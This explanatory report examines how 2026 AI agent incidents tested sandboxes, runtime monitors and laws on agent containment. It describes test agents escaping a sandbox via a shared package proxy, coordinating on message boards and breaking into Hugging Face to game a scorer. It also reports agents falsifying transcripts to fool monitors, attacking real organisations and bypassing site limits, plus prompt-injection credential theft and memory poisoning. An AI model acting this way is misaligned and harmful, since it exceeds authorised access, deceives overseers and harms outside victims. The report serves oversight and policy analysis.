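This decline in attention, called approval fatigue, also leads people to turn off permission prompts. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

The study suggests that a classifier and a person together are not much safer than the classifier alone. Auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, so using both would have reduced the misses to 110. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16, but people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

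An attentive user can also be wrong about what they are approving. The employee in Anthropic's February exercise mistook the attacker's prompt for an ordinary request from a colleague, and Claude stole the credentials in 24 of 25 tries. Classifiers that judge actions by what the user appears to want had nothing unusual to detect, and Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

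All 25 tries used one prompt, so the result measures how reliably that prompt worked, not how often attackers can deceive employees. Even a monitor that inferred the employee's wishes perfectly could have approved the theft, because the employee was mistaken about what the request would do. Auto mode's newer rule forbids sending secrets outside, whatever the user asks, so the decision no longer depends on the user's intent. The classifier still has to recognise that something is a secret and that the destination is outside.

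### Harm without a harmful step

Ray's daily limit on transfers addresses harm that no single action reveals. A monitor that checks each transfer separately could approve a long series of small ones, so Ray's version keeps a running total for each recipient and refuses any transfer that would take the total over the limit. It catches the series because someone knew in advance to count money.

A monitor often has no obvious total to track across an agent's actions. An agent maintaining a company's servers might loosen an access rule to fix an error, keep system logs for less time to save space, and copy a backup to a more convenient location. Each change has a plausible reason, but together they could expose the company's data and remove most of the evidence.

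OpenAI's whole-sequence monitor is meant to catch such patterns, but an agent's work can extend beyond the sequence a monitor receives. When an agent delegates part of a job to a subagent, the subagent's monitor receives the first agent's instruction where a user's request would normally be. Anthropic notes that the task then looks fully authorised, so auto mode also checks the task when the agent delegates it, while the user's request is still available for comparison.

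An attack can also span several sessions. Anthropic warns that if an attacker plants an instruction in an agent's saved memory, the agent will load it again at the start of every session. A monitor that records only the current session could not trace the instruction to its source.

An agent's chain of thought might reveal a purpose that its separate steps don't, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that the chain of thought of the company's newest model was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

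### What an imperfect monitor is worth

Anthropic replies that its classifier "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable", and that its value depends on what the user would do without it. A classifier that catches 83% of overeager actions is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise run an agent with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who would otherwise read every command carefully. Given how people respond to permission prompts, more users are probably closer to the first case.

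Some evidence from real use supports this. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work people do in each.

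A monitor's misses matter less when a different kind of safeguard covers them. A second judge may make the same mistakes as the first, as the testers and auto mode did. A hard boundary does not judge intent, so it fails for other reasons. An egress control, for example, would have stopped the theft in the exercise with the deceived employee. Schneider's analysis also shows that monitors enforcing "never" rules combine well. A run has to satisfy all of them, so adding one cannot undo the protection of another, though it may block additional harmless actions.

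*NOMOS* (2026) tests a system that turns written policies into fixed checks on tool calls. On a set of simulated banking tasks, the checks cut the success rate of prompt injections to zero for two unrelated agent models. Because the checks don't rely on the model's judgement, they should keep working if a company switches to a model that is easier to manipulate. But in 8 of 288 tests with one model and 11 of 140 with the other, a payment still went to the wrong payee, one the user already had on record. The success rate did not count these payments. The checks allowed payments to those payees, and a monitor looking for signs of the user's consent might well have allowed them too.

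## What happened when constraints failed in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, and security software monitored the network around it. The incident therefore tested both sandboxing and monitoring against agents that were good at hacking and kept trying for days.

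Two accounts from August describe it in detail: a technical report by OpenAI, and an outside investigation by staff of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In the outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report what they learned in six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for their analysis. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text. They relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. They did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, and OpenAI drew on their work when writing it, so agreement between the two accounts is weaker confirmation than agreement between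 independent accounts would be.

### From a note in May to a break-in in July

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop customers from using its models for hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out through flaws in the package proxy, a service they all shared.

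The trouble had started two months earlier, in May, when an agent in training needed a missing file and left a note in the shared service asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which grew into a message board. OpenAI then had several chances to intervene.

| Date | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet through a flaw in the shared service | An internal team noticed the message board and some disallowed internet access |
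| 27 June | Scanned the internal network, which set off an alert | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | Responders discovered that agents had administrator control of the service, took it offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | Resumed cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | Did not detect it |
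| 11–13 July | Compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems | Did not detect it |
| 17 July | | Contacted Hugging Face, which had disclosed the attack a day earlier, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Took over more of OpenAI's infrastructure, which set off another alert | Stopped the evaluation and connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

OpenAI made the connection nearly eight weeks after the first sighting of disallowed internet access. By then, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was also testing, played a smaller part.

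Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the July message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. OpenAI had meant to keep all these agents isolated from one another.

The two accounts differ on the agents' goal. OpenAI writes that they were looking for solutions to their tasks. According to Wijk and colleagues, they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce answers that would pass, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. They attacked another company to get past this check, which OpenAI had never built, as far as the investigators could tell.

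Both explanations describe reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. If OpenAI is right, keeping solutions off the internet would remove much of the incentive to do this. But if the outside investigators are right, agents might still attack any system that could reveal how they were being scored.

### The service inside the boundary

The sandbox's network rule made an exception for the shared service, and OpenAI had given many of the agents the same credential for it. Agents used that credential to build the first message board, without exploiting any flaw. This supports the low score that Coder's chief executive guessed for OpenAI's handling of credentials. OpenAI removed the shared credential in early July, but agents then built the second board using only the permissions they needed to install packages.

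On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then got out through the shared service, which those controls trusted. OpenAI's two layers of defence were less independent than they appeared, because a flaw in one service was enough to defeat the second.

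Fixing the flaws that the agents had already used did not stop them for long. OpenAI brought the rebuilt service online early on 6 July, and agents used it to reach the internet less than two days later. A repair can end an attack by ordinary malware, which exploits a fixed set of flaws, but these agents looked for new ones.

OpenAI has since removed the service from this environment. It now requires risky code to run in virtual machines and puts a second, separate network barrier around the whole computing cluster. The second barrier is the more important change because it should still work if an agent takes over everything inside the sandbox's barrier.

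### Alerts about the network, but not about the agents

The alerts in June and July came from general security and system monitoring, which detected network scans, an outage and unusual account use but was not built to identify what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI already used monitors that read a model's chain of thought, but mainly on its internal coding agents, not on research workloads such as this evaluation.

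Such a monitor would have had plenty of evidence to read. OpenAI describes the models as "highly explicit" in their reasoning about deceiving the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found agents that joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their task. OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring because of this incident, which makes the incident an easy test.

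A monitor also needs an accurate record. Some agents learned to hide their cheating from the scorer by making a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. Both statements could be true if they concern different records, but the published accounts don't make clear whether they do. A monitor that relies on a record the agent can alter doesn't meet Anderson's requirement that it be tamper-proof.

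### What training had rewarded

Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal tests, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. Some of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible, because the weakness the agent had to exploit could not be exploited in the required way. ExploitGym had warned that some tasks might be impossible for this reason.

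This doesn't prove that impossible tasks make a model break rules, because an agent that solves its task stops working, while one that is stuck has more time to explore and come across the message board. OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to take part. Either explanation is a reason to check that a task has a legitimate solution and to limit how long an agent can spend on it.

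Training had also rewarded agents for going around obstacles. OpenAI told one agent to set the time on a social media post through an interface that had no way to do it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI found that this type of out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Part of that model's training had also taken place while the first message board was open. OpenAI thinks that using improvised channels in training made agents more likely to think of using one in July. If so, the boundary leak in May did lasting damage, because repairing the service could not undo what the model had learned.

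OpenAI's review shows only that these behaviours rose as training went on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that gives better evidence that training can cause them. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulated tests, some based on the Hugging Face incident, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies. The same model without that training misbehaved less. Another model generated all the simulated systems' responses, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen on real systems.

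### The decisions to carry on

On 27 June, responders knew that agents in a hacking test were using a shared service to pass messages and to reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised letting the test run. On 5 July, responders found that agents had administrator control of the service, and OpenAI took it offline. The people in charge of incident response did not yet know that the message board existed or why it mattered. They repaired the software, reported the flaw to its maker and let the evaluations restart after two days.

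That would be a reasonable way to handle a faulty program, but it did not address why the agents kept trying to get out. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs OpenAI launched from 7 July onwards, so keeping the evaluations off would have prevented this attack, even if the service had remained flawed and the model's training had not changed. Of the four causes, the human response was the one OpenAI could have corrected most quickly with what it already knew.

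The warning signs are easier to recognise in hindsight. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to do things that look like hacking, so people can easily mistake an alert about them for a false alarm. Anthropic had a similar problem when its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. In June, the evaluation continued because nobody had decided that it was dangerous enough to stop. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning behaviour. If the alert is severe, it expects the responsible teams to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule will interrupt some harmless experiments, and it still depends on staff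 following it when an important run is at stake.

### Similar incidents elsewhere

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into a total of three real organisations. The models could reach the internet because of the misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

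In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model in the January case accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to quit. When it could not quit, it looked for other ways to finish and attacked a stranger's machine. A working way to quit might have prevented the attack.

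The most serious of the four involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, since its prompt had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access and they treated what they found as part of a simulation. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 case. Clearer signs that the systems were real had little effect on the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes its models' behaviour partly to reasoning that was biased towards continuing the task. It has also asked outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment that may be false.

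The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately allowed internet access in a hacking exercise. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models in July. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent invented several people online and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

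AISI's sandbox did what its designers intended. No agent escaped or tried to attack AISI's other systems, and the attempted harm used a connection that the rules allowed, as in the Cowork leak. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of an alert about unusual data transfers. By then, though, the behaviour had gone on for about three days, and the alert had come from general security monitoring.

| Case | Known extent | Did agents have to get past a network boundary? | What brought it to light |
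|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | About 700 agents | Yes | An OpenAI alert, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack |
| Anthropic's four incidents | 7 runs | No, a mistake had left the internet open | Anthropic's search of past transcripts |
| AISI | 10 of 122 runs | No, AISI had allowed internet access | An alert about unusual data transfers |

All three organisations had monitored their evaluations less closely than the danger required. OpenAI had pointed its chain-of-thought monitors mainly at coding agents. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. AISI had no monitor designed to follow the exercise while it ran. All three had treated tests as if nothing important could happen in them, which is true only if the test's boundary holds. A test of dangerous abilities, with the usual safeguards off, arguably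 needs stronger constraints than a finished product.

Later disclosures concerned agents that were not supposed to be hacking. In September, OpenAI reported that its agents had interacted in unintended ways with the websites of US government agencies. These included the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to The Insider's Russian-language news report *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. The report also mentions a crude, unsuccessful attack on the Department of Education's site, which the research lab Transluce traced to agents that were probably OpenAI's.

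### Would the safeguards in finished products have helped?

OpenAI argues that its production safeguards, which it had switched off or left out for the test, would have identified the activity as unsafe. This claim groups together three safeguards that work differently.

OpenAI's cyber classifiers block dangerous hacking requests from customers, and the company found that they would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. This is probably true, but ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks, so a classifier that blocks hacking would have stopped the test before any agent got stuck. We can therefore learn little from the finding about an agent that starts with a harmless task and turns to hacking because a tool fails.

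OpenAI also repeated the test with the software and standing instructions that it uses in Codex. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. That is a very large improvement, but instructions are not a hard limit, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If the number of attackers had fallen in the same proportion, 700 would have become about seven. Seven agents might never have organised a joint attack, but a single agent found the 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials that it shared with the others.

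The third safeguard, auto-review, is the closest to a runtime monitor for this kind of behaviour. It uses another model to check actions that need elevated permissions before they run. OpenAI replayed records from the incident and found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Stopping most steps of a long attack may well stop the attack, since later steps depend on earlier ones. But agents in a replay can't react to a block, and agents this persistent might well have tried another route. Auto-review might also have missed posts to the message board, because posting required no permission the agents lacked.

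Anthropic's results are a reason to be careful with such claims. In July, it wrote that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its own incidents. When it tested them on the three main cases, it found that its cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, but auto mode only two. A new monitor that reads the chain of thought after the fact missed the Mythos 5 case, the worst one. Based on the model's reasoning, the monitor concluded that the environment was simulated and that no real harm was being done. OpenAI's confidence in its own chain-of-thought monitoring rests on agents that stated plainly what they were doing, but a monitor can also be misled when a model's reasoning has led it to a false account of its situation.

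OpenAI is probably right that customers using Codex with its safeguards on faced much less risk than the evaluation suggests. The evidence that the safeguards would have detected the behavior is good for the classifiers but preliminary for the others, and no outside investigator has confirmed it.

### From test environments to ordinary work

The tests differed from ordinary use in ways that made harm more likely. The models were told to attack something and ran without their usual safeguards, including cyber safeguards in the Anthropic and AISI tests. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow.

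Agents also run into impossible tasks outside hacking tests, because tools break, files go missing and websites return errors. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes cases that Anthropic disclosed in October. When a university's online analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview used a flaw in the server to finish the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5, while practising on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. One case happened outside testing, when an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 for internal work and the model found a way to query a state agency's database without paying the fee.

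These cases were far less serious than the break-ins, and Anthropic believes they did minimal harm, but they show the same persistence in models doing everyday work. The police tip also shows that such an act can go unnoticed for more than two months. Haiku sent it on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. The police had already marked it as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. That is a reasonable precaution for a test, but a product meant to use the web can't work without access to it.

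The weaknesses in the boundaries apply to deployed agents more directly than the rates of misbehaviour do. Companies that deploy agents also give them access to shared services, broad credentials and permitted connections, and many have smaller security teams than OpenAI. Customers can also turn off a product's optional safeguards. The events of July were so bad because a very capable model had a huge number of parallel runs and a reason to keep trying, a combination that deployed agents usually lack.

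### How often do constraints hold?

None of these incidents answers that question. The share of bad runs was about 1 in 23,500 in Anthropic's July review and 1 in 12 in AISI's exercise. Anthropic's figure is so much lower partly because Anthropic counted every run that might have had internet access, while all of AISI's runs did have it. The rate also varied by model. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. AISI's runs also weren't independent, because some agents used accounts and files that earlier agents had left behind.

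Even with better counts, these would not be failure rates for sandboxes. Anthropic's agents had an open path to the internet, and AISI's sandbox held. Only OpenAI's agents had to get past a network boundary. Once one of them found a way out, it could tell the others, so hundreds of agents following the same route are closer to one failure than to hundreds.

The known cases are also a biased sample. Anthropic's first search missed an incident, the victims of its incidents had not noticed them, and OpenAI traced its agents to Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had gone public. Other failures have probably gone undetected. Successes mostly go unreported too, because a company has little reason to announce that a sandbox refused a connection and the agent went back to work.

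Controlled tests can count attempts as well as escapes, but so far they have not measured how often normal sandboxes have gaps. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), an Anthropic study, found that recent Claude models reached outside deliberately weakened sandboxes in a fifth to a third of tempting scenarios, but went on to misbehave there far less often than earlier models. Because the researchers had weakened the sandboxes themselves, the study measures how readily a model uses a gap that already exists. To estimate how often normal sandboxes have gaps, someone would have to count attempts against intact sandboxes and find the successful ones by some means other than the monitors under test.

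## What does the law require, and what does it add?

Much of what the public knows about the failures of 2026 comes from the companies responsible, which investigated themselves and decided what to publish. A law can dictate what they must disclose. It can also establish who is responsible for an agent's actions, require them to compensate people harmed, and set a minimum standard for companies that would otherwise build weaker constraints to save time or money. No sandbox or monitor can do any of this. But a law can't directly block an agent's actions, such as opening a network connection. It imposes duties on companies in advance and penalties or damages afterwards, so it protects people only as far as companies respond to it.

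### The EU AI Act, duty by duty

None of the duties below, which come from the AI Act the EU adopted in 2024, explicitly requires a security sandbox. Most of the Act's technical duties concern high-risk systems, which are safety components of regulated products or systems for listed purposes such as hiring, education and border control. The agent that repaired the date function is not high-risk, but it would be if an employer used it to rank job applicants. Separate duties apply to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

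The main high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Lawmakers wanted the necessary standards and support to be in place first (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *AI Act*). The Omnibus changes that took effect on 2 December 2026 concern new bans and the marking of AI-generated content (the Slovenian regulator, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*), and have little to do with containing agents.

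| Duty | What the Act requires | Sandbox, monitor or outcome? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | The system can record relevant events automatically throughout its life | The recording part of a monitor | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | People can follow the system's operation, override it and stop it | A monitor, in the form of a person | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
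| Robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | The system withstands errors and attacks to an appropriate level | An outcome | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Deployers' duties (Article 26) | The organisation using the system monitors it, keeps its logs and suspends it if it appears dangerous | A monitor of no particular kind | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Systemic-risk models (Article 55) | The provider tests the model, reduces its risks, secures it and reports serious incidents | An outcome, plus disclosure | 2 August 2025 |
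| Serious-incident reports (Article 73) | The provider of a high-risk system reports serious harm, normally within 15 days | Only disclosure | In practice, with the high-risk duties |

Article 12 requires a log, but it doesn't require anything to block an action, or expressly require that the system be unable to alter its own record. This matters for agents because outside investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the OpenAI transcripts they evaluated. Companies must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Anthropic discovered in September 2026 that one of its models had broken into a stranger's machine in January, so a company that deleted its logs after six months could have missed a similar case.

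Article 14 comes closest to requiring a runtime monitor. People must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, and the system must halt in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to trust the system too much. Users approve more than nine in ten of Claude Code's permission prompts, which suggests that awareness may not be enough. A company could satisfy much of this article on paper with an approval prompt that its staff accept by reflex, although the Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

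Article 15 requires AI systems to resist outsiders who exploit their weaknesses to change their behaviour, which clearly includes prompt injection. Providers can choose the safeguard, so a good sandbox would help them comply, as would anything else that achieved the same resistance. The Hugging Face attack is a harder case because no outsider manipulated OpenAI's agents. Article 15 also covers faults that arise when a system interacts with its surroundings, and a regulator could try to apply that part to an agent that attacks other systems on its own initiative.

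The duties for systemic-risk models also leave the means open. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a more detailed, voluntary document, and those that don't sign it may show that they comply in other ways. The code mentions sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines, among its measures against a model copying itself out. This is the nearest the EU's rules for these models come to prescribing the technology.

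Fines for breaching most of these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The Omnibus also expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

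The Act uses the word "sandbox" only for a supervised trial, described in Article 57. A company develops and tests a system for a limited time before selling it, under a plan agreed with a national authority. The authority gives guidance, writes an exit report and can suspend the trial if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce. A company that follows the plan and the guidance in good faith is safe from fines under the Act but remains liable to anyone it injures. That division is sensible because people outside the trial never agreed to take part. Regulators can also learn from the trial how an agent behaves before they have to judge one. The trial does not contain the agent unless somebody also builds a security boundary.

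### What American states require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law doesn't require a particular sandbox or monitor. Each company writes its own rules, and the state can penalise it for breaking them or making false statements about them.

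The law makes a company's promises enforceable but doesn't guarantee that they are good ones. A company with a vague framework can comply more easily than one that commits to precise limits. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to search its records for misbehaving agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, so the maximum fine equals about two days of that search.

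The statute also sets a high threshold for harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy the California law and the EU code, defines severe harm as including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The Hugging Face attack fell far short of both. California's reporting duty covers some smaller events, such as a loss of control that injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Whether the agents that falsified their transcripts met these conditions is arguable, and that ambiguity is a problem because the conditions determine whether a reporting deadline starts.

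New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the California law closely but shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours. The shorter deadline helps victims only if the event counts as a reportable incident. The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

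California added auditing laws in 2026, and Illinois also has an audit law. Audits address a weakness in laws that rely on publication, because an outsider can compare what a company promises with what it does. Before July, for example, OpenAI could truthfully have written that it used chain-of-thought monitors, but an auditor with access to its systems could have learned that they mainly watched coding agents. How much an audit adds depends on that access and on whether the auditor tests the monitor or only reads documents about it.

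### Twelve weeks between access and notice

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal had refused some of the agent's requests, and the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The boundary that failed belonged to Services Australia, which was responsible for the ageing system. The agent reached aggregate statistics and internal program files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

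Documents released by the Australian government allowed Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* to reconstruct what followed.

| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security problems | 84 |
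| 11 September | Services Australia's security team finds the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 93 |

The 84 days before the email consist of two delays. For up to 55 days, OpenAI didn't know about the incident, so a legal deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of one would have made no difference. Only better monitoring could have shortened that period. For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew and didn't tell the agency. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. A 72-hour deadline running from 12 August would have required notice by 15 August. The flaw stayed on a live government website, where anyone else could have found it, for another month.

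The strongest practical argument for compulsory disclosure is that when a victim can't detect an intrusion, the company running the agent may be the only party with any record of it. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's email. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which agents did things nobody intended.

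But the laws in force would probably not have required OpenAI to report this incident. Nobody died or was injured, no critical infrastructure stopped working, and the model was not on the market. The EU and California use criteria like these, though the details differ, to decide what counts as a serious or critical incident. To protect people like the portal's operators, a reporting duty would have to cover unauthorised access itself, regardless of damage, and require notice to the affected organisation as well as to a regulator.

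The agency that receives a report also needs to be prepared for it. OpenAI described its finding as a security vulnerability and sent it to an inbox that Services Australia checked once a day. Agency staff rated the incident as low impact and treated it as an ordinary software flaw, so the AI Safety Institute didn't hear about it until four days after they had confirmed it. Their rating was reasonable given the damage, but they overlooked that an agent had broken in without anyone telling it to, which the institute exists to study. A law could name one office to receive such reports and pass them on.

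OpenAI says it now notifies people before it fully understands an incident. It told the New South Wales government about a later case within 48 hours. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* links this to new alarms that monitor training runs in real time. The earlier notice came from a faster monitor and a decision to share incomplete information. A statute can require companies to share incomplete information, but it has no effect on an incident that no monitor has detected.

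### What the inquiries have produced

The Australian parliament had already set up a committee on AI in August. OpenAI appeared before it on 6 October, and Kwon apologised and supported mandatory reporting (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). In early advice to the prime minister on 12 October, the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies and requiring companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026).

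The government went further on 10 November, when it accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review by its own agencies and announced a new AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. The recommendations are worded more tentatively than the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the one on reporting, which is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government has kept the review's findings secret and plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

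The committee's final report followed in late November with 46 recommendations, none of which changes the law by itself. The report recommends giving evaluators "employee-like access" to AI companies, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). It also recommends extending a protection called limited use, which stops regulators from basing a penalty on information that a company had to hand over about an incident. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise the company for what they found.

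This is a compromise between learning from failures and punishing them. A company that expects every report to become evidence against it has a reason to define incidents narrowly and have its lawyers rewrite each sentence. But if the company holds the only records, as in the Medicare case, an independent investigation may have little else to work with. The protection is easier to defend when a company reports promptly and completely than when it waits a month.

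In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) noted that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation. Two weeks later, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the subpoenas also covered marketing materials, and that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law the day before.

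The FTC can use an old law, the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, against a company that misleads customers about a sandbox. It can also act against unfair practices that cause consumers substantial harm they could not reasonably avoid. For a first offence, it usually orders the company to change, because it generally cannot fine a company for breaking the ban until the company has violated such an order. Consumer law also doesn't fit a case like Hugging Face very well, because the victim there was not a customer OpenAI had deceived.

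### When no person directed the intrusion

Australia's federal police did not open a criminal investigation into the portal incident. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, they said that nobody had formally reported a crime and that they saw no need for further action at this stage. So no court has decided whether OpenAI broke the law, and there are good reasons to doubt that a prosecution would succeed.

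Computer-misuse laws usually depend on what a person intended. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The basic British and Australian offences also require the person to know that the access is unauthorised. A court cannot convict an agent, and the employees who asked a question about medical spending apparently had no such intention. A person who tells an agent to break into a system does have that intention and is using the agent as a tool.

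Two arguments might get around this. Australian law can attribute intent to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated an offence. A company that keeps running its agents after learning that they attack outsiders would also find it harder to claim that it never meant this to happen. Nobody has established how well either argument would work for an AI agent.

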